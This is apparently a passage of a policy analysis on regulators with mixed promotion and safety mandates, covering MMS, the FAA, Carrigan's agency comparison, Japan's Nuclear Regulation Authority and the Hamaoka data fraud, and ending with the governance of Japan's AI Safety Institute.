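The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling while leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting the government's oil and gas revenue. On 20 April 2010 Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The worst previous American offshore spill, from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989, had released about 250,000 barrels, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*.

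Within about a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A new revenue office opened by October 2010. A year later the department divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management.

Most commentators thought the agency had obviously failed. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* described it as a captured regulator and quoted Larry Williamson, an MMS district manager, who explained his inspectors' acceptance of gifts from oil companies by saying they went skeet shooting together "all the time". *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), from the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, called the disaster "entirely preventable" and criticised MMS for failing to rein in BP. The national commission on the spill instead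 named "failure of industry management" as the clear root cause, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), which also counts the weak regulator among the contributing factors.

Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public administration, thinks critics overstated the conflict between missions. He devoted two chapters of his Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), to MMS, and later turned the dissertation into a book. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) describes a university seminar where he presented his case.

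He first points out that the functions reformers wanted to separate in 2010 had already been working apart for 28 years. The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 because its predecessor, the US Geological Survey, had allegedly neglected revenue collection in favour of science. To prevent a repeat, the department put revenue and offshore regulation in separate units, with the revenue staff centred in Colorado and most of the regulators near the Gulf, chiefly in Louisiana.

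Carrigan added that the worst misconduct in the Inspector General's reports before the spill, including gifts and sexual relationships with people from the industry, was largely in the revenue unit. For years Congress had concentrated its criticism on revenue collection and paid little attention to safety regulation. He reasoned that if the revenue staff had been corrupting the safety regulators, Congress would probably have noticed. Investigators did document trouble moving production data between the offices, which made it harder to collect revenue. That suggests the units had too little contact rather than too much.

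The point about misconduct is weaker than the one about geography. Williamson, the manager whom Time quoted, ran the office at Lake Charles in Louisiana and was talking about rig inspectors, so gifts had reached the safety side as well. Congress's silence is also ambiguous, because legislators who wanted more drilling had little reason to look for lax inspection.

Carrigan reached a different conclusion about safety and energy development. According to a review of his 2017 book from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which he co-directs, he found more scope for conflict between the two because the officials responsible for oversight worked closely with those who leased the seabed. Political and public pressure to produce more oil was strong for about fifteen years before the spill, and this close working relationship meant that the pressure could affect safety.

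The leasing side of MMS matters much more to the question of promotion than its revenue office. Carrigan's evidence makes the removal of the revenue office look irrelevant, but it gives some support to the later split, which put safety enforcement and energy development in different bureaus. Even that split was limited, because both bureaus remained under the interior secretary and Carrigan traced much of the pressure to Congress, presidents and voters. In the worked example, these are the people who set the rewards at 1.0 and 0.4, and they can keep setting them after a reorganisation.

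### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote flying as well as to keep it safe. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress ended this dual mandate by rewording the FAA's legal duties. It did not create a new agency or move any staff.

The change was also incomplete. Biber quotes the federal code as it stood in 2000, four years later, when it still directed the FAA's administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In 2009 he still used the FAA as an example of an agency with conflicting goals.

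The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, had done much of the certification work.

The FAA lets manufacturers' staff do such work partly because they know the aircraft better than its own engineers do, and because it would need many more specialists to do everything itself. Removing promotion from the statute did not address this dependence. NISA had a similar weakness because it relied on operators' knowledge.

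Defenders of a dual mandate could add that airline travel became much safer in the decades before 1996, while the FAA still had a duty to promote it. Safety may help promote aviation more than it helps promote most industries, because people who are afraid of crashing don't buy tickets. But that makes the FAA's review of the 737 MAX harder to explain, since an agency that cared only about Boeing's long-term sales would have had good reason to examine the software more closely. The short-term interest in getting an aircraft approved on time is a more likely explanation. Changing the mandate can weaken that interest only if the agency's managers, and the legislators who question them, also change what they praise and complain about.

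### What disasters leave out

All of these cases became well known because something went badly wrong, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Nobody wrote an inquiry report on regulators that combined promotion and safety for decades without a catastrophe, or on separate safety regulators that prevented one.

Carrigan opens his dissertation with three disasters that happened under regulators with several purposes: the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and Fukushima. These cases are weak evidence that mixed duties cause disasters, because such regulators are common. In Carrigan's data on American federal agencies, 38 of the 49 agencies with a regulatory programme also had a programme of another kind. If structure made no difference and every regulator were equally likely to have a disaster, about 78 per cent of disasters would still happen under regulators with several purposes,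 and the chance that three out of three would do so is about 47 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since Japan's regulators are not in the data.

The same caution applies to separate regulators. Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes show that separation does not prevent every accident, but they cannot show whether it makes accidents rarer.

Comparing an industry before and after a reform has a different problem. Governments usually reform a regulator just after a disaster, when they are also passing new rules and hiring inspectors, and company directors are frightened. If safety improves, the comparison can't show which of these changes caused it. A reform can also appear to work by chance. If an industry has a disaster once every 25 years on average, the five years after a reform will pass without one about four times in five, even if the reform achieves nothing.

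In an inquiry, investigators can read emails and interview officials to find out whether a promoter's worries changed a decision, as they did with NISA and the emergency zones. But to learn how often mixed duties do harm, researchers have to study agencies chosen for reasons other than their failures.

### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan attempted this with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget used to grade federal programmes from 2002 to 2008. Part of the grade was a score from 0 to 100 for how far a programme had achieved its goals. Carrigan grouped 1,062 programmes by agency and averaged the scores for each, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. He called an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

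| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| Multiple-purpose regulators | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that did not mix the two averaged 56.9, or 9.0 points more than those that did. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for an agency's funding and political leaning, and the same when he adjusted for funding and compared agencies within the same department. That is about a fifth of the average multiple-purpose regulator's score.

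The difference is meaningful, but agencies' scores varied far more for other reasons. The standard deviation across all 144 agencies was about 20 points, and the best multiple-purpose regulator scored 86.8. In Carrigan's calculation, mixed purposes, funding and political leaning together accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

Within multiple-purpose regulators, Carrigan found that regulatory programmes did about as badly as other programmes, averaging 49.0 against 48.2. If agencies were sacrificing regulation to their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored badly and the rest well. That is the pattern in the worked example with competing tasks, where safety effort falls to zero while promotion stays at 1.0, the level a separate promoter would choose.

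Regulation seems to be unusually hard to combine with other work, though it isn't unique. Carrigan tested six other kinds of programme, including grants, loans and research. For five of them, agencies that combined the programme with something else did not do significantly worse. The exception was services that federal employees deliver directly.

Confusion over goals partly explains why multiple-purpose regulators perform worse. In staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, an average of 29.1 per cent of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 31.9 per cent at agencies that only regulated and 32.3 per cent at those with no regulatory duties. These differences are small, and when Carrigan took them into account, multiple-purpose regulators still performed significantly worse.

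*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), a later article, offers a more specific explanation. Agencies with more programmes again performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. An agency that both funds and inspects a company has this problem, as does an agency with a dual mandate, so this is the closest that Carrigan's statistics come to the case of NISA and METI.

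These results call for caution. A PART score measures whether a programme met its own goals, and an agency could meet them all while the risk of a rare disaster grew. Perhaps few of the "other" programmes promoted an industry, since the category also covers grants, research and services to the public. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so a handful of them could account for much of the group's high average. The scores also had a political tilt. A Republican president's budget office graded the programmes, and agencies about as conservative as the Department of the Interior tended to score 11 points higher than those about as liberal as the Department of Labor. That gap is larger than the effect of mixing purposes, although Carrigan adjusted for agencies' politics.

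It is also uncertain whether mixed duties cause poor performance. Congress may give them to agencies whose work is already messy and who would score badly under any structure. Carrigan considered whether poor performance had led governments to break agencies up. He argued that this would understate the problem, because the worst mixed agencies would have left the sample. His comparison therefore moderately supports separation. It is much better evidence than a list of disasters, but it measures how well agencies meet their goals on average, and any link to accidents is a guess.

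### What a split costs

Carrigan accepts that mixed missions harm performance, but his formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that a joint agency can still do better than separate ones if the tasks need coordination. He does not conclude that governments should always separate regulation from other work. According to the review of his book, he sees a costly cycle in which governments combine functions to improve coordination, divide them after a scandal, and may combine them again when the separate offices stop talking to each other. Offshore oil has gone through most of this cycle, from the Geological Survey to MMS and then to the separate bureaus.

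After the financial crisis, there was a public debate about whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should both set interest rates and supervise banks. At a hearing in March 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, stressed the knowledge the Fed had built up. Supporters of keeping both roles together said that supervising banks gave the Fed data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that the Fed might set rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor.

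Congress left bank supervision at the Fed but created a vice chairman to take responsibility for it. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau, formally still part of the Fed, whose head the president appoints. So Congress treated the two differently, according to how much each seemed to gain from the central bank's other work.

Biber doubts that splitting agencies can solve most conflicts between goals. On public land, he points out, separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation would keep interfering with each other, and the body set up to coordinate them would face all the same conflicting goals. This objection is weaker for safety and promotion, because a safety inspector and an export promoter do not need the same land and can usually do their jobs without agreeing.

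A more serious drawback is excessive caution. Biber mentions the Food and Drug Administration, which must both keep dangerous drugs off the market and get good ones to patients quickly. If critics blamed such an agency only for harmful drugs, it would have little reason to consider patients who suffered while a useful drug awaited approval. A safety agency with no responsibility for an industry's success could make the same mistake, for example by delaying a safer reactor design while older reactors kept running. Lee (2019), a law professor at the University of Southern California, raises a related concern about giving each agency one core mission. He argues that an agency that ranks its own duties will neglect some of them, but that Congress also imposes significant costs on government and the public when it divides those duties among agencies.

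Governments can also keep a joint agency and have someone else monitor it. In Biber's mildest version, a second agency comments on the first one's decisions but can influence them only by persuading or embarrassing people. A stronger version gives the second agency a veto. For example, under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service can block another agency's project if it would drive a species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law.

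A joint agency may also change from within if the law requires it to hire different people. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Agencies such as the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers had to hire environmental specialists to write these documents, and Biber thinks the new staff may gradually have changed their agencies' priorities.

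Each of these arrangements has a drawback. An agency that can only comment is easy to ignore. A veto that citizens can enforce leads to lawsuits and delay. When the president's office reviews agencies' decisions, as the Office of Management and Budget does with new regulations, the White House loses some of the time it saved by delegating them.

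## What did the 2012 nuclear reform change, and what lasted?

Parliament passed the law creating a new nuclear regulator before NAIIC listed what one would need. The commission submitted its report on 5 July 2012 (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). Eight days earlier, the official gazette had published the act establishing NISA's successor, the NRA. NAIIC's criteria therefore did not shape the act's first text, but they are a useful standard for judging it.

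### What NAIIC asked for

The commission set five conditions for the new regulator:

- Independence: its chain of command, responsibilities and working methods should be separate from the rest of the government, the operators and politicians.
- Transparency: it should publish minutes of its dealings with operators, politicians and promoting bodies. Parliament should make the final choice of its members after hearing outside advice.
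- Professional skill: its staff should meet international standards, and the no-return rule should have no exceptions.
- Consolidation: one organisation should handle communication, decisions and control in an emergency.
- Initiative: it should keep up with new knowledge and go on reforming itself under parliament's supervision.

The *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (English version, Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012) partly meets several of these conditions. Article 1 identifies the problem that a single government organisation had acted as both promoter and regulator.

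Parliament also left the Nuclear Regulation Authority's place in government open to change. The act's supplementary provisions required the government to review it within three years in light of NAIIC's report. One option was an independent commission under the Cabinet Office. The act as revised in June 2022 still places the regulator under the Ministry of the Environment.

### A commission outside METI

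The NRA is an Article 3 commission. Its chairman and four other members "exercise their authority independently" under Article 5. The permanent staff form a secretariat, whose head takes orders from the chairman. The NRA can make safety recommendations to other parts of the government and ask what they did in response.

These clauses cut the legal mandate and the chain of command, two of the four ties to METI. Safety is the only mission of the NRA's commissioners, and they decide on reactors themselves, whereas NISA relied on a minister's authority.

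The Environment Ministry works on reducing carbon emissions, so its minister might also want reactors running. The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* lists carbon neutrality by 2050 among Japan's reasons for reviving nuclear power. This conflict of interest is milder than METI's, and Article 5 matters more than the choice of ministry because it keeps the decision away from any minister.

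Government policy has since put some pressure on this independence. In February 2025 Japan adopted an energy plan to "make maximum use of nuclear power", according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA had refused one restart in November 2024, and it suspended the review of two more reactors in December 2025. Both decisions went against what the government wanted from the industry.

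The 2012 reform also filled the legal gap behind NISA's unfinished earthquake re-check. Parliament changed the reactor law to let the regulator apply new standards to existing plants, a practice called back-fitting. An old reactor now has to meet the current rules before it can restart. This is probably the reform's most important safety change, and parliament could have made it without moving the regulator, by giving NISA the same power.

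### Choosing the commissioners

The prime minister appoints the chairman and commissioners with the consent of both houses of parliament. This further weakens ministers' control, because a minister cannot appoint an ally alone. But parliament has less say than NAIIC wanted, because it can only accept or reject the prime minister's choices.

If a nuclear emergency is in force and the houses of parliament fail to vote within ten days, the prime minister can fill a vacant chairmanship and ask for their approval afterwards. A similar clause covered the first chairman and the first four commissioners. The emergency declaration for Fukushima was still in force in September 2012, so Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda used the clause to appoint all five without a vote. Parliament approved them the following February. Until then, the new regulator's leaders had no more parliamentary backing than NISA's.

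The ordinary procedure worked at the first change of members, in 2014. World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator* reports that the cabinet chose the geologist Akira Ishiwatari and the university professor Satoru Tanaka, and that both houses approved them. They replaced Kunihiko Shimazaki, the NRA's lead seismologist, and Kenzo Oshima, a former ambassador.

Commissioners serve for five years. The prime minister must remove one who becomes disqualified, for example by taking a job at a nuclear company. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss a commissioner only for incapacity, a breach of duty or misconduct, and only after hearing the NRA's opinion and obtaining the consent of both houses. METI could rotate a NISA official to another post without meeting any of these conditions.

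Commissioners are less protected when their terms end. The act allows reappointment, so a commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy the cabinet. A government that dislikes a strict commissioner can let the term run out without explaining itself. The first members were especially exposed because the act gave two of the four commissioners two-year terms and the other two three-year terms. Shimazaki and Oshima left when their short terms ended. A non-renewable term, perhaps of seven years, would have removed this pressure, but the NRA would have lost experienced members sooner.

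Ishiwatari's later career gives some evidence that the terms protect dissent. In February 2023 the commissioners considered changes to the reactor law that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years. Ishiwatari objected, and the NRA postponed its decision to the next meeting. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, he objected again at that meeting and lost by four votes to one. He stayed in office until his second term ended in September 2024. An official in an ordinary ministry could hardly have voted in public against a bill that the cabinet wanted. However, his vote did not stop the bill, and a majority of commissioners may still give way when one member refuses to.

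### Ties to the nuclear industry

Article 7 bars anyone who runs or works for a nuclear business, or works for an association of such businesses. The rule guards more against regulatory capture by industry than against METI's influence, since it concerns financial ties and loyalties to companies.

The act's bar covers only a person's current job, so an engineer could leave a power company and become a commissioner days later. The government partly closed this gap on 3 July 2012 with its own rules for choosing members. Candidates could not have worked for a nuclear operator or its group in the previous three years, or received more than a set amount from any one operator, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. These limits are not in the act, so a later cabinet can relax them without a vote in parliament.

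Once in office, commissioners may not hold a post in a political party, and they need the prime minister's permission for paid outside work. The NRA must publish rules on research donations from operators, including what commissioners have to disclose. A commissioner who leaks a secret can go to prison for up to a year, but one who breaks the donation rules can at most be dismissed.

Strict limits of this kind make hiring harder in a small profession, where many of the people who understand reactors best have worked for a company that runs or builds them. A three-year wait is a reasonable compromise for five senior posts, but applying it to the whole staff could leave the regulator with too few engineers.

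### The no-return rule

METI rotated officials through NISA, which tied their careers to the ministry. The no-return rule addresses this by barring NRA secretariat staff of every rank from transferring to government organisations that promote nuclear energy.

NAIIC wanted no exceptions, but for the first five years, until September 2017, the act allowed them where there were "unavoidable grounds" connected with an official's motivation or ability. The exceptions were useful because the NRA needed NISA's staff immediately, and some of them had joined METI expecting to spend only a few years on nuclear safety. Forcing all of them to stay permanently could have driven away people the regulator needed, or kept people who did not want to be there.

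The rule has two gaps that did not close in 2017. It covers officials who leave the NRA but does not stop METI officials from joining the NRA. It also does not specify how much of a large ministry counts as an organisation that promotes nuclear energy. If the government counts only the energy bureaus, an official could still resume a career at METI by working on trade.

A neighbouring clause restricts secretariat officials from taking jobs outside government that might make citizens doubt their fairness. It is aimed at the retirement jobs in utilities that NISA's officials could hope for. The wording is loose, so its effect depends on how strictly the government interprets it.

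### Money, recruits and the absorption of JNES

Leaving METI also ended the regulator's reliance on the ministry for funding, because the NRA draws up its own budget request. The act directs the government to secure money for staff and equipment and to set up a way of keeping the accounts separate, though it doesn't guarantee any particular sum. The cabinet and parliament can still underfund the regulator, but they have to do it more openly.

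The act also directs the government to improve pay for specialists, reserve enough posts for new recruits, build training facilities and send officials abroad to study. These measures address the shortage of specialists that had held NISA back. The act lists "private business operators", both Japanese and foreign, among the places where the government should look for recruits. Hiring from companies is a sensible way to gain expertise, but it also brings in people whose habits and friendships come from industry, and the strict tests for commissioners do not apply to them.

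Parliament also ordered the government to abolish JNES, NISA's technical support body, and move its officials into the NRA's secretariat. A 2013 law dissolved JNES, and the merger took place in March 2014. Licensing officials and many of the analysts had previously had different employers. After the merger, a commissioner who doubted an operator's calculation could ask the NRA's own staff to repeat it.

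A regulator with in-house analysts may still not consult them. NISA had used JNES to check the operator's risk calculation for the Tomari plant, but the NRA made no comparable check of the earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant, and that omission mattered a great deal.

### Open meetings and records of contacts

Article 25 requires the NRA to disclose the information it holds as fully as possible, and Article 24 requires an annual report to parliament. The NRA added its own rules when it opened in September 2012. The commissioners hold their regular meetings in public and broadcast them online. When officials meet the companies they regulate, the NRA publishes who attended and what they discussed.

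Openness leaves all four ties in place but makes pressure through them easier to see. NISA's head could argue against wider emergency zones over a working lunch in 2006, whereas an NRA commissioner making the same argument at a regular meeting would be on camera. But people can move awkward conversations elsewhere, so it is important to know which contacts the rules leave out.

The clearest signs of weakening come from 2022. That summer, former METI officials took the three most senior posts in the NRA's secretariat. This broke no rule, since the no-return rule restricts only where officials go next. Officials barred from returning to METI have less reason to please it, but they may still share its outlook and know its staff well. From July, secretariat officials also discussed the operating life of reactors with METI officials several times without keeping minutes, before the commissioners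 had taken up the subject in public. An anti-nuclear group, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, revealed the contacts that December. The NRA's rules had required records of contacts with operators but not with other ministries, although NAIIC had specifically asked for minutes of dealings with promoting bodies. The NRA later extended its rules to such contacts. The unrecorded discussions bore on an important decision, the change in the law that Ishiwatari voted against. No record shows whether METI changed the secretariat's position, which minutes would have helped to establish.

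### The refusal of Tsuruga 2

In 2015 the Japan Atomic Power Company applied to restart Tsuruga 2, its reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Under the rules that followed the Fukushima accident, a reactor's important buildings may not stand on a fault that could move. The NRA concluded that the company had not ruled out such a fault beneath the reactor. In November 2024 the NRA refused the application, the first time it had refused one.

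The refusal is good evidence that the commissioners can make a decision that costs the industry a lot of money, because large utilities jointly own the company and the government wanted more nuclear power. The NRA placed the burden of proof on the operator, so scientific doubt about the fault counted against a restart. Before 2011, doubt about tsunamis had helped TEPCO.

The case is weaker evidence about the effect of moving the regulator out of METI. The NRA also had stricter rules than NISA, and the accident had changed what the public would tolerate. A reformed NISA with the same rules might also have refused, although a METI minister would have had a strong reason to ask for more time.

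### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres south-west of Tokyo, is in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. To restart two of its reactors, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the site could experience. The plant's whole earthquake design depends on that estimate.

Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. A committee of outside lawyers found that employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Of 225 suspect assessments, at least 208 involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices. The committee lacked the records to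 judge the other 17, according to a later Xinhua report, 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

The case developed over more than a decade:

- By about 2012: the falsification begins.
- February 2014 and June 2015: Chubu applies for reviews of Units 4 and 3.
- 2019 and 2021: whistleblowers raise concerns inside the company, and senior managers dismiss them.
- September 2023: the NRA broadly approves the estimate of ground motion, 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration).
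- February 2025: an outside tip reaches the NRA, which begins its own inquiry.
- Late December 2025: the NRA suspends the review.
- 5 January 2026: Chubu makes the problem public. The NRA schedules its first open meeting on the case for two days later.
- 31 March 2026: Chubu submits its account of the facts by the NRA's deadline, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* records.
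- September 2026: the committee's findings come out. Chubu decides to withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman resign.

The NRA handled the tip much better than NISA handled the one it inherited in 2001, when officials disclosed the informant's name to TEPCO. The NRA opened an inquiry, and press accounts describe the informant only as a whistleblower or an outside source. The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* reports that METI separately ordered Chubu to give it an account by 6 April. Under the old arrangement, both inquiries would have gone to the same minister.

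Whether the NRA acted quickly enough is harder to judge. About eleven months passed between the tip and the public announcement, and for ten of them the restart review stayed open even though the NRA had reason to doubt something the review depended on. A quiet inquiry can protect the evidence and the informant, and an anonymous accusation may be false. But people living near the plant had an interest in knowing about the NRA's doubts, and it could have paused the review without saying who had prompted the pause.

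The more serious failure came earlier, when the NRA examined the estimate for years and approved it without noticing anything wrong. しんぶん赤旗's *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026) reports that Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, questioned the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, about this on 24 November 2026. Tatsumi cited the committee's report as showing that the people behind the fraud most feared a cross-check, an independent calculation by the NRA. The report also suggested that some of the misconduct would never have happened if the NRA had made such checks. Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering whether to require operators to keep important data traceable, but that it would not carry out cross-checks. The newspaper belongs to Tatsumi's party, which opposes nuclear power, so its emphasis needs some caution, but the chairman's refusal is on the public record.

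A rough calculation with invented figures shows why a cross-check would have worked. Suppose honest calculations for a site average 1,000 gal, with a standard deviation of 100, and an employee picks a wave of 870 gal. If a regulator ran 20 calculations under randomly chosen conditions, their average would typically fall within about 22 gal of 1,000 (100 divided by the square root of 20). An average as low as 870 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million attempts. Real calculations are not perfectly random, but the chosen wave would still stand out clearly. Checking the company's own 20 waves would reveal nothing, because the employee picked them to agree.

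Traceable data would also help. If Chubu had been required to keep every calculation it ran, inspectors could have asked why it submitted these 20 and discarded the rest. This would require less of the NRA than a cross-check, but it relies on the company to keep complete records, and employees willing to give false explanations might also leave calculations out.

Yamanaka's position has a reasonable defence. A regulator that repeats every calculation needs a staff to match, and operators may become careless if they expect someone else to find their mistakes. Cross-checking a random sample would need far fewer staff. If the NRA had repeated a random 5 per cent of assessments, the chance of missing all 208 bad ones would have been about 0.002 per cent. A 1 per cent sample would have had about a seven in eight chance of catching at least one.

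Hamaoka therefore reveals little about the tie to METI, which the reform had already cut. It is mainly evidence that a regulator separated from its ministry still depends on what operators tell it. In The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, said he thought ground-motion data required such specialised knowledge that colleagues inside Chubu could not easily check it. The NRA gained people who could check it when it absorbed JNES, but it did not use them to do so.

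By 1 December 2026, the NRA's secretariat had placed the violation in the most serious of four categories, according to unnamed sources quoted in Japanese media. The sources expected a penalty by the end of the year.

### Slow reviews and few restarts

Supporters of nuclear power complain that the NRA takes too long. Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity. All of them were idle within 14 months of the accident. World Nuclear News reports that by September 2026, 15 had resumed operation and 17 were in the restart process, including the two at Hamaoka whose applications Chubu was about to withdraw. Roughly one reactor a year has restarted since the NRA opened.

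Delay adds to carbon emissions and spending on imported fuel if gas plants replace the missing nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing that output with gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour adds about 2.8 million tonnes of emissions a year. A commission whose only mission is safety does not have to account for these effects. Biber's example of drug approval would lead one to expect this excessive caution, and a body that also had to consider energy supply might have worked faster.

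However, the number of restarts makes the NRA's role look larger than it was. At least 22 of the original 54 reactors had neither restarted nor entered the restart process. TEPCO is dismantling ten of those, at Fukushima Daiichi and neighbouring Fukushima Daini. Owners gave up other old reactors because meeting the new rules would have been expensive and the reactors would then have had few years left to earn the money back. It is fair to say that the rules closed these plants, but parliament had decided that old plants should meet new standards.

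Approval by the NRA does not guarantee a restart either. Two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant passed the main safety review in December 2017, yet the plant was still waiting to restart at the start of 2026. The NRA caused part of that delay by barring the plant from operating for more than two years over security failures. Much of the rest came from the need for the local prefecture's agreement, which no reform of the regulator would have removed.

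Faulty applications from operators account for some of the slowest reviews. The Tsuruga 2 review took nine years, and the NRA halted it twice because of problems with the company's documents. In one case, company staff had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from boreholes near the possible fault. At Hamaoka, nine years and seven months passed between the first application and the approval of the ground-motion estimate, much of it spent discussing false data. These two reviews cannot show how quickly the NRA deals with a complete and honest application. Settling the argument would require separating the months the NRA spent examining documents from the months it spent waiting for the company to supply them.

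Slow reviews may also have contributed to the fraud. The committee found that some of Chubu's staff felt under pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. But the falsification began around 2012 at the latest, at least a year before Chubu filed its first application, so a slow review cannot have started it. Without a cross-check, a quicker review would only have led the regulator to approve the false estimate sooner.

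## Who does Japan's AI Safety Institute answer to?

J-AISI answers to more than one minister, under a mix of committee arrangements, the general law on agencies like IPA and a series of government plans. Unlike the NRA, it has no founding act that settles who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them and whose orders its staff follow. It began with an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023, a month after an AI safety summit in Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on strengthening the institute. J-AISI opened in February 2024.

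### Policy from the Cabinet Office, staff from IPA

The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety, according to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). Twelve ministries and agencies take part, among them METI, the Digital Agency, the Defence Ministry and the police. IPA and four research bodies also take part: the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics and RIKEN. AIST and IPA are both under METI. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a steering committee that assesses the institute's projects, and the secretariat in IPA carries them out.

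According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Cabinet Office and the relevant ministries give J-AISI "government policies and directives". The institute then studies how to evaluate AI systems, examines possible standards and considers how to put them into practice. It reports its plans and results to the council. The report calls J-AISI a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that the participating bodies handle information under different rules and that the layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

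METI is one of twelve ministries on the council, so it has much less control over the institute than it had over NISA. But METI's minister also appoints the president of IPA, which employs the institute's staff. The staff would normally follow the council's instructions, although they depend on IPA for their jobs.

METI also works directly with the institute as joint secretariat for the study group that updates the AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary rules that METI issues with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Version 1.2 came out in March 2026. METI openly helps write the guidelines, so they cannot count as a safety body's independent view, even if the advice is sound.

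### J-AISI's mission

J-AISI's mission is more mixed than NISA's was. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper on revising the national AI plan, set out a proposed mission for the institute: to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It listed these purposes:

- spreading products and services that use trustworthy AI;
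- speeding up innovation and making Japan's AI industry more competitive, partly through international standards;
- preventing AI from causing events that threaten national security, such as harm to people's lives and property.

Only the last of these is mainly about preventing harm. A discussion paper does not create legal duties, so this is not strictly a dual mandate, but the paper could affect what the staff choose to work on. The Cabinet Office paper on strengthening the institute, also from April, calls J-AISI a public third-party body that checks AI from an expert and neutral standpoint. It is hard for a body to stay neutral about AI products if it is also responsible for spreading their use.

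The mixture has a reasonable defence. A hospital that can test an AI system properly is more likely to buy a good one and less likely to harm patients with a bad one, so a guide to testing serves both safety and promotion. Most of J-AISI's published work does both. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool with its source code and data, and it has written guides to data quality and to handling AI incidents. In the worked example of an agency with two tasks, g would be negative for such work, and separating the tasks would waste knowledge. Safety and promotion would conflict when a test gave reason to keep a product off the market.

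The two aims can also conflict over public anxiety. Experts advising the Cabinet Office discussed whether J-AISI could ease people's fears about AI. One warned against talking about "dispelling" anxiety, and said the important thing was to tell people accurately where the risks were. If the government judged J-AISI by how reassured the public felt, its staff would have a reason to tone down bad news, as NISA had in the dispute over evacuation zones.

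### Money, careers and the director's other job

Funding probably gives METI its strongest control over the institute, because METI's minister approves IPA's budget. The institute's July slides show its committees and teams, but not how much it spends or which ministry funds it.

Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted to change this arrangement. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a paper on the government's response, quotes the party's proposal that the Cabinet Office should share formal responsibility for J-AISI's work. The party wanted this partly to give the institute secure funding and enough full-time staff on site. If the Cabinet Office also provided money, METI would find it harder to cut the institute's budget without another ministry noticing.

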